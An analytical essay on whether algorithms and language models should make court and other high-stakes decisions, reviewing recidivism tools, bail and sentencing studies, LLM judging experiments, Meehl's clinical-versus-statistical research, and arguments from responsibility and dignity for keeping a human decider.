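*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with people who had no legal training. Participants recruited online read short descriptions of Broward County defendants, including age, sex and criminal record but not race, and predicted whether each person would reoffend within two years. The majority vote of 20 participants was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS on the same defendants. A simple formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well.

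The finding about the simple formula has held up better than the one about people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges never do, and that people did considerably worse in later experiments without this feedback. Participants also saw only a few relevant facts, while a judge has to find the relevant facts in police reports, victims' statements and lawyers' speeches. But the comparison with a two-factor formula does not depend on how the participants learned, and it supports Rudin's argument against secret formulas.

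Researchers often measure such tools by the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The pretrial tools in one systematic review scored between 0.64 and 0.73, so they rank the wrong person higher in roughly three out of ten pairs. This is clearly better than chance, but far from a reliable prediction of what a particular defendant will do. Few validation studies report calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match actual reoffending rates.

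### Bail judges against an algorithm

The strongest evidence that an algorithm could improve on judges comes from bail decisions. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on a large set of New York City cases and simulated its release decisions. The model could have reduced "crime" by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people while keeping "crime" at the same level. It could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities.

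The study suggests why the judges did worse. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they released high-risk people accused of minor crimes and jailed low-risk people accused of serious ones. A model that imitated the judges' decisions did better than the judges, as fixed formulas do in hiring, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently.

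"Crime" in these figures mostly means failing to appear in court, so a 24.7% reduction does not mean that assaults would fall by a quarter. Some people miss court dates because they forget, and a reminder costs less than jail or an algorithm. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) found in *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* that text-message reminders reduced missed court dates for minor offences in New York City by about a fifth.

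The gains also rest on a simulation. Kleinberg and colleagues had to try different assumptions about what defendants jailed by even the most lenient judges would have done if released. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York cases with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing these judges' decisions with an algorithm's only where those mistakes occurred improved the results. Whether replacing all their decisions also improved the results depended on how one weighed detention against misconduct.

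The result also does not carry over to the tools that courts actually have. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues studied the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine facts about a defendant's age, charge and record. Following its recommendations would have produced more errors than judges made on their own, especially false positives, in which cash bail is demanded from people who would not have reoffended. A purpose-built model may predict better than New York's judges in a simulation while a simple points system does worse than judges elsewhere, so the claim that algorithms predict better than judges is too general to justify buying one.

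### What judges do with a score

No court has let the New York model decide bail. Where courts use such tools, judges see a score and then decide for themselves, so a court considering one needs to know whether seeing the score improves judges' decisions.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Imai, Jiang and colleagues describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023). Judges received the assessment in a random half of the cases, and in those cases they followed its recommendation about 70% of the time. But they made wrongful releases and needlessly harsh decisions about as often with the assessment as without it, regardless of the defendant's race or sex.

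The 70% agreement rate does not show that the assessment influenced judges. A judge who never looked at it would also agree with it in many cases, because her decision and the assessment both depend on the charge and the record. The null result is also limited, because a trial with 1,891 cases in all, and outcomes that occurred in nearly 30% of them, could easily have missed a difference of three percentage points. A difference that size would affect many people in a large court system.

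In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, which introduced a risk tool in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges often ignored the tool, and its influence declined over time. According to a rough simulation in the study, always following it would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending.

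The judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. They were more lenient than the tool towards young offenders, whom it rated as risky, and towards people who were married or had jobs. Their leniency towards young offenders may not have been a mistake if they thought these offenders deserved less punishment, which the tool did not try to estimate. But Black offenders received longer sentences relative to the recommendations, and it is hard to think of a legitimate reason for that.

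Some judges have useful information that the tool lacks. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) compared 62 bail judges and found that a minority improved on the recommendations when they overrode them. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the tool tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address does little to predict misconduct. The number of judges is small, but the contrast suggests that a court should find out whose overrides help before it encourages or discourages overriding in general.

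Evidence from other places is mostly weaker. A 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues found small falls in imprisonment and reoffending after courts introduced risk tools, but more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the effects so far have been modest at most, and find no sign that judges rely on the tools too much. A judge's freedom to ignore a score can be used to defend it, but that freedom also means the score may change very little.

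### Language models and the letter of the law

Researchers have compared language models with judges by changing one feature of a case and seeing whose decision changes.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with an experiment that 31 US federal judges had already taken. The model and the judges each decided an appeal in an international war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. GPT-4o was strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken the same test resembled the model. Rewording the model's instructions did not make it behave more like a judge.

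Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges from an earlier experiment. The task was to decide which state's law applied in a lawsuit over a traffic accident. According to secondary reports, GPT-5 made the legally correct decision 100% of the time and the judges 52%. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), an account of a lecture by Eric Posner, confirms that the models applied the rules without mistake and says the judges occasionally got facts or law wrong.

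The researchers counted every departure from the formally correct result as an error, as the original experiment had done. But some judges had to apply a flexible standard instead of a strict rule, and a judge who reaches an unexpected result under such a standard may be using discretion that the law gives her. The gap therefore does not mean that GPT-5 is twice as good a judge. Posner thinks the judges' willingness to depart from a rule may be a strength that the model lacks. In the lecture, he observed that law students also apply rules rigidly and that few people would want them as judges.

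His reading is plausible for a rule that was not thought through. A judge who refuses to fine an ambulance driver under a ban on vehicles in a park has understood the ban better than someone who applies it literally. But the war crimes experiment varied how likeable the defendant seemed, and a judge who bends the law for a likeable defendant will apply it in full to an unpleasant one. The experiments cannot distinguish good discretion from favouritism, because both appear as departures from the rule.

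*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models from 2024 and 2025 with lay people, lawyers and judges in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. Models told to follow the law largely ignored whether the result was just, and models told to do justice disregarded the legal rules. People balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy for a party made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people. Whoever writes the instructions therefore chooses between law and justice, a choice judges normally make case by case.

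The choice of model can matter as much as the instructions. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test in which five AI systems advised someone who could earn more by breaking a contract and compensating the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The systems were advising a party, not judging a case, but scholars also disagree about the legal theory behind the question. A court that bought one of these models might take a side in that debate without noticing.

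### Whether the better advocate wins

A judge has to be open to argument without simply agreeing with whoever argues best. Suttle and Lillis tested how well language models do this, using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four AI models wrote arguments for each side. Then 20 model versions, most released in 2025 and including some of the same models, decided who should win. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each should have won about half the time if only the merits had mattered.

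The stronger advocate in a pair typically won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on which model judged. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. Some of this advantage is legitimate, since a good advocate may raise a point that the judge would have missed. In a follow-up, Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate the arguments from the real case and set it against the same advocate without them. The version with the arguments won more often in all eight pairings, but only slightly. Legal content therefore accounts for part of the effect, though it is unclear how much.

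The order of the arguments also affected the verdicts, which is harder to defend. When the researchers swapped which side came first, between 11% and 58% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. The large commercial models were at the lower end, at 11% to 18%. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning did worst, although it had seemed the least persuadable in the main test. Good advocates apparently had less effect on it because it could not distinguish good arguments from bad ones.

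In another test, relevant to judges who use a model as an assistant, the researchers asked each model for a decision and then gave it an argument for the other side. One version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the opposite conclusion in 11% of cases when given only the argument, but in 55% when also given its own earlier answer. GPT-5.1 changed its answer much less often in the second setting. A judge who questions a model's draft may therefore get agreement when she wanted a second opinion, and how often this happens depends on the model.

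Human judges also respond to good lawyers, and these experiments do not measure whether judges or models respond more. But a party who can pay for a better advocate already has an advantage in court, and using a persuadable model could increase that advantage.

### An examination for judges

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could write an acceptable judgment. Three models from 2025 took the examination that lawyers must pass to join Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about public contracts. The models had the same time limits as the human candidates but, unlike them, could search legislation and earlier rulings. The official examiners marked the results.

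The written part required a full judgment and had a pass mark of 50 out of 100. The researchers also asked an older model, GPT-4o, to mark the judgments using the official criteria.

| | Examiners' mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The examiners gave all three models zero for their use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each of them 28 out of 30. The judgments misapplied real provisions and sometimes cited ones that did not exist. Serious errors would have disqualified all three models regardless of their marks, but a court that used one model to check another's judgments would have passed them all. GPT-4.1's text looked at first glance like professional work, which probably makes such errors harder to notice.

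The models did much better at checking formal requirements, such as whether someone had paid the right fee or filed an appeal on time, than at writing the judgment. On 101 earlier cases, GPT-4.1 averaged about 98% accuracy on these checks. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, and each model took only one examination, once, which is a small sample. But the gap matches how courts have begun to use AI.

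In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that a system could correctly predict how a good judge would decide a case and still be undesirable as a judge, because its prediction comes from correlations in legal texts, such as patterns of syntax. If he is right, even a perfect mark from the Polish examiners would not show that a system should judge cases.

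### What courts automate now

Judges already use AI for research and drafting. According to the University of Chicago Law School, surveys suggest that a majority of US federal judges use AI tools in some capacity. One appellate judge openly asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the answer did not decide the case. Guidance for judges in several countries allows them to use AI for summaries, translation and finding precedents, but advises against using it to make the decision.

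Some courts have tested AI that drafts judgments in routine cases, according to *Učinkovitost algoritama u pravosuđu pravno i moralno upitna*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug. A court in Frankfurt tested a system called Frauke on air passengers' claims. It analyses earlier judgments and drafts new ones for judges to edit. Taiwan tested a tool that drafts full judgments in drink-driving and fraud cases, including the facts and legal reasoning, for a judge to review. Both tools are forms of decision support, but a judge with hundreds of similar cases may change very little in a finished draft, and a drink-driving judgment can send someone to prison.

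The article also describes a semi-automated Estonian procedure, supervised by human officials, for claims of up to €7,000. It is not the "robot judge" that the press has written about since 2019. Estonia's justice ministry denied in 2022 that it was developing one.

In a 2024 speech, Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, suggested that AI could save time and money on largely mechanical decisions, such as calculating pensions, benefits or compensation for lost earnings. He also called for a debate about whether this would violate human rights. Bug objects that somebody has to decide which cases are simple, and that a seemingly routine dispute can have serious consequences for the people in it. If courts send only small claims to machines, many poorer people will not get a human judge, while people with large claims will.

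### AI arbitration

Private arbitration may adopt AI faster than the courts, because the parties can agree on who or what will decide their dispute. In *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) present Arbitrus, a system that they say performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. They built the system and are selling it, so both claims need independent evidence.

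The American Arbitration Association, a large arbitration provider, was more cautious. In November 2025 it introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing, and a human arbitrator reviews each award before it becomes final.

The case for AI arbitration is weaker when an employer's standard contract requires a dismissed worker to use it than when two companies freely choose it for a cheap, quick decision about an invoice. The companies can probably look after themselves, but the worker may have had no real choice. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act, a court can overturn an award only on narrow grounds such as fraud or bias. An ordinary mistake about the law is usually not enough, so she would have less chance of correcting one than she would after a trial.

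### Decisions reserved for people

Since 1978, French data protection law has forbidden courts to base a decision that assesses someone's behaviour on automated processing that evaluates their personality. A court could not, for example, base a prison sentence on an automated personality profile, though it could use software to calculate a deadline.

The EU AI Act treats courts mainly as a high-risk setting. Annex III covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts or law, or apply the law to a case, as well as similar uses in arbitration and other dispute resolution. Suppliers of these systems will have the same kinds of duties as suppliers of hiring tools, also starting on 2 December 2027. The category excludes purely administrative uses, such as removing names from published judgments.

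The Act's introductory recitals add that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that final decisions must remain "a human-driven activity". Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but do not create duties by themselves. The articles contain no equally plain ban on AI judges, so the strength of this principle will depend partly on how courts read the human oversight requirement.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to assess a person's risk of committing a crime if the assessment relies solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. A tool like COMPAS could be difficult to classify because it combines a person's criminal record with questions about the rest of their life. A court that wanted to use such a tool would at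 least have to show which facts about the crime supported the assessment, and the defendant could then respond to them.

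## The argument that the more accurate decider should decide

Rules that reserve the final decision for a judge have to meet a simple argument. If a machine decides more cases correctly than the judge does, keeping the judge means accepting wrongful detentions and releases that the court could have avoided. In full, the argument is:

1. The decision has a correct result.
2. A machine reaches that result more often than people do.
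3. A person who overrides the machine makes the results worse on average.
4. Nothing else matters enough to justify the extra errors.
5. So the machine should decide.

Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), call a common version of this the "Awful Human Argument" and reject it. The fourth premise sets aside every reason for wanting a human decider that has nothing to do with accuracy. The first three can fail even for someone who cares about nothing else. ("More often" also has to allow for the cost of each kind of error.)

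### Formulas against experts

Evidence for the second premise is much older than current AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked how best to combine facts already collected about a person. In what he called clinical prediction, a professional forms an overall impression. In statistical or "mechanical" prediction, a fixed rule is used instead. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's conclusion that in all but one of 16 to 20 studies, the rule did about as well as the professionals or better. Meehl was cautious about this result because nearly all the studies were about predicting reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training.

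One of them, by Theodore Sarbin, compared two ways of predicting the first-term grades of 162 students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk put each student's school rank and aptitude score into a formula. Counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, saw the same two numbers along with personality tests, a long questionnaire and an interviewer's notes, and then met the student. Despite the extra information, the counsellors did no better than the formula. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the men's grades and 0.69 with the women's, compared with 0.45 and 0.70 for the formula.

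In 1989 Meehl returned to the question in *Science*, with Robyn Dawes and David Faust. By then there were nearly 100 comparisons, and in virtually all of them the statistical method equalled or beat the experts. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a larger analysis of 136 studies, including predictions of medical diagnoses, job performance, parole violations and bankruptcies. A difference counted only if it was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct.

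| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Mechanical prediction clearly better | 64 |
| About equal | 64 |
| Experts clearly better | 8 |

In most of these studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more. Their training and experience made little difference. The full version, published later as *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), reports that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies.

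These results support a weaker premise than the one the argument relies on. In nearly half the studies neither side had a real advantage, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer the machine. Grove and Meehl count ties in favour of the formula because it is cheaper, which matters to a hospital's budget but is a separate argument from accuracy. Meehl once estimated that deciding about a patient in a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

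In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout turn the findings into a "Golden Rule" that, given the same evidence, statistical rules predict social outcomes at least as reliably as experts, and typically more so. This is a good reason to test a formula against the people now making a decision, but it doesn't show that any particular product will outperform them. The model that Kleinberg and colleagues built outperformed New York's judges in a simulation, but the Public Safety Assessment did worse than judges elsewhere.

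### Noise

Formulas do well partly because they are consistent. In *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (1956), Meehl joked that clinicians feed test results into "that rusty digital computer in our heads". Kuncel and colleagues likewise conclude that people are good at collecting information and less good at combining it.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call the inconsistency "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. Noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same problem, whereas bias is a tendency to err in one direction. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* explains their three types of noise. Level noise is a difference between people's average judgments, as when one judge is generally harsher than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases, so two judges who are equally harsh overall may disagree about which offenders deserve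 longer sentences. Occasion noise is variation within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

Kahneman and his co-authors measured noise at an insurance company by having underwriters price the same fictional customers independently. The median difference between two underwriters was 55% of the average of their two quotes, as it would be if one asked for €7,250 and the other for €12,750. For the company's claims adjusters, the figure was 43%. According to Econlib, when the researchers asked 828 executives from various industries how much variation they expected among experts like these, the usual answer was 10%.

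Noise adds to error even when it averages out. If the right price is €10,000 and half the underwriters quote €7,000 while the rest quote €13,000, the average is perfect and every quote is wrong. Statisticians split the mean squared error of a set of judgments as follows:

Mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The underwriters have no bias and noise of 3,000, so their mean squared error is 9 million. A formula that always quotes €12,000 has a bias of 2,000 and no noise, so its mean squared error is 4 million. The formula is more accurate by this measure, even though it overcharges everyone.

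Solove and Matsumi think that inconsistency can have virtues, because a bias that affects only some decisions does less harm than one that affects all of them, and a machine can repeat its bias on an enormous scale. This is a serious point about hiring, where applicants can try several employers, but inconsistency does little to help a defendant, who has only one judge.

### Broken legs

Many people who accept that a formula is better on average still want someone to overrule it when it is obviously wrong. In Meehl's standard example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. Then the researcher learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick to the 84%. Broken legs are too rare to include in the formula, but there are many such rare facts, and together they could affect a lot of people.

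Meehl's reply is that people see far more broken legs than there are. He and Grove argue for this by arithmetic. Suppose each prediction is simply yes or no, and a person disagrees with the formula in a share *d* of cases. In every disagreement exactly one of them is right. If the person is right in a share *r* of the disagreements, then

person's accuracy − formula's accuracy = *d*(2*r* − 1)

The person can be more accurate overall only if they are right in more than half of the cases where they and the formula disagree. If the formula is right 70% of the time, the person 60%, and they disagree in a fifth of cases, three out of four of the person's departures from the formula are mistakes. Grove and Meehl say people fail to notice this because they remember the errors they prevented and forget the ones they introduced.

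The calculation does not show that every kind of departure is a mistake. Grove and Meehl concede that most disagreements may arise because the person weighed the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently, rather than because of any special facts. These errors could hide a small number of excellent overrides. For example, among 1,000 cases with the accuracies above, 20 of the 200 disagreements might involve a real broken leg, and the person might be right in 18 of those.

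| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Person decides every case | 600 |
| Formula decides every case | 700 |
| Formula decides, and the person overrides it in the 20 real exceptions | 716 |

The best policy lets the person intervene, but very rarely. If she also treats about 25 of the other 180 disagreements as broken legs, the gain disappears. Grove and Meehl therefore recommend a high threshold for overriding. In the cinema example, anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows that a man in a hip cast stays at home. A parole board that relies on a prisoner's "change of attitude" usually isn't sure whether the attitude has changed or what would follow if it had.

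Early experiments support the third premise fairly well. Pollock's notes describe a study of 543 students in which counsellors who knew the formula's prediction still tended to do worse than the formula alone, although the difference was only borderline significant. Dawes, Faust and Meehl report a similar result for diagnosing progressive brain damage. A rule identified 83% of new cases correctly, while experienced clinicians identified 58%. When the clinicians saw the rule's answer, they improved to 75%, so their remaining departures from the rule made them less accurate overall.

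In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested real broken-leg overrides separately. Angelova and colleagues have since come close to such a test by comparing bail judges, and a minority of those judges improved on the recommendations by overriding them. The third premise is therefore true of most people in these studies, but not all.

A broken leg is an extreme case of a more general difficulty, which is that everyone belongs to many groups and the odds differ between them. Meehl's own chance of dying within a year rose when an insurer counted his damaged heart valve and fell when it counted his daily five-mile walk. Eric Loomis complained that his COMPAS score described a group of similar people and not him. Grove and Meehl would answer that group odds matter even to an individual in a single case, since someone forced to play Russian roulette once would choose a revolver with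 one bullet in its six chambers over one with five. Loomis could not refuse all comparison with other people, but he could reasonably ask why the court had chosen that group.

### Exceptions and language models

A scoring formula has no input for a hip cast, but a language model can read about one in a nurse's note and infer that the patient will not be going to the cinema. Some machines can therefore now use facts their designers did not foresee. In the Boston emergency department study, the model worked from whatever the staff had written down and still found the diagnosis more often than the doctors did.

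A decider must also give a rare fact the right weight, and models have had trouble with this. *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on medical questions that invite a familiar answer but contain something that makes it wrong. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, did poorly compared with doctors and were overconfident. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) examined cases where a rule deserves an exception. In one, the instructions allow at most $10 for a bag of flour, and the flour costs $10.01. Most people would buy it, but models tended to follow the rule even when doing so was pointless.

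Both studies used models that are now old, and the second suggests the weakness may not be permanent. Telling models to apply ethical frameworks failed, and asking them to reason step by step helped only slightly. But after training on people's explanations of their own choices, the models made much more human-like exceptions, even in situations unlike those in the training.

Meehl's complaint about clinicians also applies to flexible programs. A program that can respond to any fact in a file can also respond to irrelevant ones, such as a patient's tone or the order in which two sides present their arguments. If it overruled a good formula whenever it found something unusual, it might make as many unjustified exceptions as a parole board does.

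The 136 older studies therefore provide little support for letting a language model decide. Grove and Meehl define a mechanical procedure as one that gives precisely reproducible predictions, and many language models give different answers to the same question on different days. The second premise needs separate evidence for language models. That evidence is so far strongest for diagnosing written medical cases and, as Posner and Saran found, for applying a clear legal rule. An institution could try to combine the benefits of formulas and language models by letting a tested formula make the estimate and using a language model only to search the file for facts the formula omits. It would have to check how many of the exceptions the model reported were real.

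### What the record leaves out

Solove and Matsumi also object that machine decisions give too much weight to whatever is easy to count. Their example is the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking of American law schools, which uses a formula to place very different schools on one list. The schools have long called the formula crude and unfair. An admissions office that relied only on grades and test scores would be consistent, but it might overlook an applicant with unusual experience or admit a class of students who are all alike.

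Grove and Meehl answer part of this. A researcher can code anything people can write down, for example by counting how often informants describe a boy as aggressive. They accept that coding loses some of the flavour of a life story, but the clinicians in the studies often had the full story, and it seldom helped them predict better. Language models strengthen this answer because they can read the story without anyone coding it first.

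However, this answer addresses only the facts that go into a prediction, not the outcome researchers use to judge it. Sarbin scored his counsellors on first-term grades, so a counsellor who correctly foresaw that a student would struggle until Christmas and then flourish would have scored worse for it. A doctor excellent at recognising medical need might have done worse than ImpactPro at predicting costs. When the recorded outcome is a poor proxy, a comparison between people and machines can favour whichever is better at predicting the proxy. A language model does not remove this problem, because someone still has to choose which outcome counts as success.

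### Decisions without a correct answer

The first premise fails for many sensitive decisions. Solove and Matsumi point out that a prison sentence, unlike a verdict, may have no correct length. Even a prediction of reoffending is less reliable than it looks, because whether a man reoffends depends partly on his sentence. In prison he may learn a trade, or learn from other prisoners how to steal cars.

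Some clinicians say they want to change behaviour, not predict it. Grove and Meehl reply that anyone who chooses a treatment is predicting that it will improve the outcome. Likewise, a judge who picks a training programme over prison is predicting that it will work better. A machine could in principle estimate the risk of reoffending under each possible sentence, and those estimates would be more or less accurate. The argument from accuracy can then support using the machine for the estimates, but it doesn't show how much weight the risk should have.

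A question with no single correct answer can still have unacceptable answers. Kahneman told UBS about a study of 208 US federal judges in which sentences for the same case ranged from 15 days to 15 years. No plausible theory of punishment supports both. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by about four years. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book, gives the difference as 3.5 years. Researchers can measure this variation without knowing the right sentence, and reducing it would make courts fairer. But a court could also reduce it with sentencing guidelines or by averaging several judges' independent decisions. And a machine that gave every burglar five years would eliminate the variation but might still be much too harsh.

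A language model told to balance what an offender deserves against the danger he poses will recommend a sentence and give reasons. Solove and Matsumi's 2024 claim that machines could not make value judgments is therefore now too strong as a claim about what machines can produce. The model may balance the two badly, as the models that Katz and Zamir tested did with law and justice. Later models may well do better, but there is no correct sentence to compare theirs with, so nobody could show that the second premise is true of this decision.

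### Reckoning and judgment

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith thinks comparing the accuracy of humans and AI overlooks a difference in kind. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is calculation, including the sophisticated kind that modern AI performs. Judgment is deliberate thought with an ethical commitment to the situation it concerns. Someone with judgment cares whether her picture of the world is true, and will give up her categories when they no longer fit. Smith argues that AI systems only reckon, because nothing matters to them.

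Smith's distinction is partly a prediction that machines will fail where the record doesn't match the world, as the pneumonia model did when it treated asthma as protective. Yet recognising the danger of sending patients with asthma home seems to have required medical knowledge more than moral commitment, and a current language model could quite possibly explain the mistake if asked. The experiments on exceptions also suggest that better training makes this kind of failure less common. Whether Smith's distinction limits machines' accuracy is an open empirical question, and it would be unwise to base a law on the answer from 2019.

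The other part does not depend on performance. A judge who sends an innocent man to prison can regret it and has to answer for it. Smith would deny that a machine had judgment even if it never made such a mistake.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had drawn a similar distinction in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. He distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by following rules, from choosing, which requires human judgment. When John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, Weizenbaum thought the question itself was obscene. He allowed that a computer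 might sometimes reach the correct verdict, but he objected that it would do so on a basis no human being should accept, however accurate it proved to be.

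## Arguments for a human decider even when the machine is more accurate

Suppose a court installs a machine that reaches the same verdicts as a good judge, imposes the same sentences, and gives the same reasons. A man sentenced to four years by the machine would have got four years from the judge. Weizenbaum would still object, and so would many other people. Because the machine and the judge are equally accurate, the man has lost something only if it matters in itself who or what decided his case.

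Several popular objections to AI judges do not apply to a machine whose verdicts match a human judge's. Zoe McCallum's article *I would rather be judged by a robot* argues that AI knows the whole law, is unaffected by the time of day and is less biased than people. In a comment published under the same title, Downes (2026) replies that people sense countless small differences between cases, including some they cannot name, and that AI systems are still toys compared with a brain of 86 billion neurons. His objection is that machines judge less accurately than people, which by assumption is not true of this machine. Part of the retired UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sumption's objection is also about accuracy. In Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* (2026), he says AI lacks a judge's ability to empathise with people's failings. If empathy helps a judge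 understand an offender, its effects should show in her verdicts, which this machine matches.

The thought experiment can show that a human decider has some value apart from accuracy, but not how much. To test how much, suppose instead that the judge wrongly sends 50 of every 1,000 defendants to prison and the machine wrongly sends 20. Keeping the judge then means wrongly imprisoning 30 more people per 1,000 defendants, and any argument for keeping her has to justify that.

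### Someone to answer for the decision

The Standard's *AI useful to courts, but must never replace human judges*, a Kenyan opinion piece, puts a common argument simply: "A judge signs a ruling and stands behind it." The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave a more careful version in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004):

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it.
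2. Nobody can fully foresee or control a machine that keeps learning while it is in use.
3. A machine cannot itself be responsible for anything.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

If a sensitive decision requires someone who is responsible for it, then a person should make it.

Most current language models fit the second premise only partly, because their developers train them before release and they do not learn from each case they handle. They can still behave in ways nobody expected. The first premise is more doubtful. In many places, a dog's owner must pay for a bite she could not have foreseen, because she chose to keep the dog. A court or hospital that chooses to install a machine can likewise accept responsibility for its errors, as Digital Diagnostics does for its eye-screening system.

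A defender of the argument can reply that compensating someone for a wrong decision is different from justifying the decision to him. In England and the United States, people generally cannot sue a judge over a wrong ruling, so she offers a defendant no compensation. But she can tell him why he got four years and not two, and either defend that reason or admit that it was wrong. The official who bought the machine can only explain why the court chose it and how it was tested. That may be enough for a patient with a missed diagnosis, who mainly wants to know whether somebody was careless, but it does not tell a prisoner why anyone thinks he deserves four years. The official could study his case and adopt the machine's reasons, but she would then be doing much of a judge's work.

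### Dignity and recognition

Matthias was concerned with harm, so his argument does not explain what is missing when every verdict is correct. The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that something is missing even then:

1. Everyone has a claim to "recognition respect", which is the respect due to a person simply as a moral agent, whatever he has done.
2. Judges and doctors owe this respect to the people whose lives their decisions change. They show it by endorsing the decision for that particular person, aware of what it will mean for him. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
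3. A machine cannot do this, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability.
4. So a judge or doctor who hands such a decision to a machine fails to respect the person, even if the machine gets it right.

Her examples include a life sentence and a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. Like John Tasioulas (2022), she concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some such cases.

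Many human decisions also fail Susienka's standard. A judge who hears forty defendants in a morning may give the last of them no more thought than a machine would. Susienka could answer that this judge is failing in a duty and that other people can criticize her and expect better, whereas nobody can expect a machine to take a person's life seriously. This answer is fair, but it changes what the argument supports. If defendants have a right to a judge's attention, a court that allows its human judges three minutes for each case violates that right too.

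It is also unclear whether anyone should have to accept this kind of respect. Susienka accepts that someone who has suffered from biased officials might prefer an AI judge, and she does not want to prevent that choice. A defendant who knew that the human judge was more than twice as likely as the machine to imprison him wrongly might well choose the same. Her argument therefore supports offering people a human decision more clearly than it supports banning automated ones.

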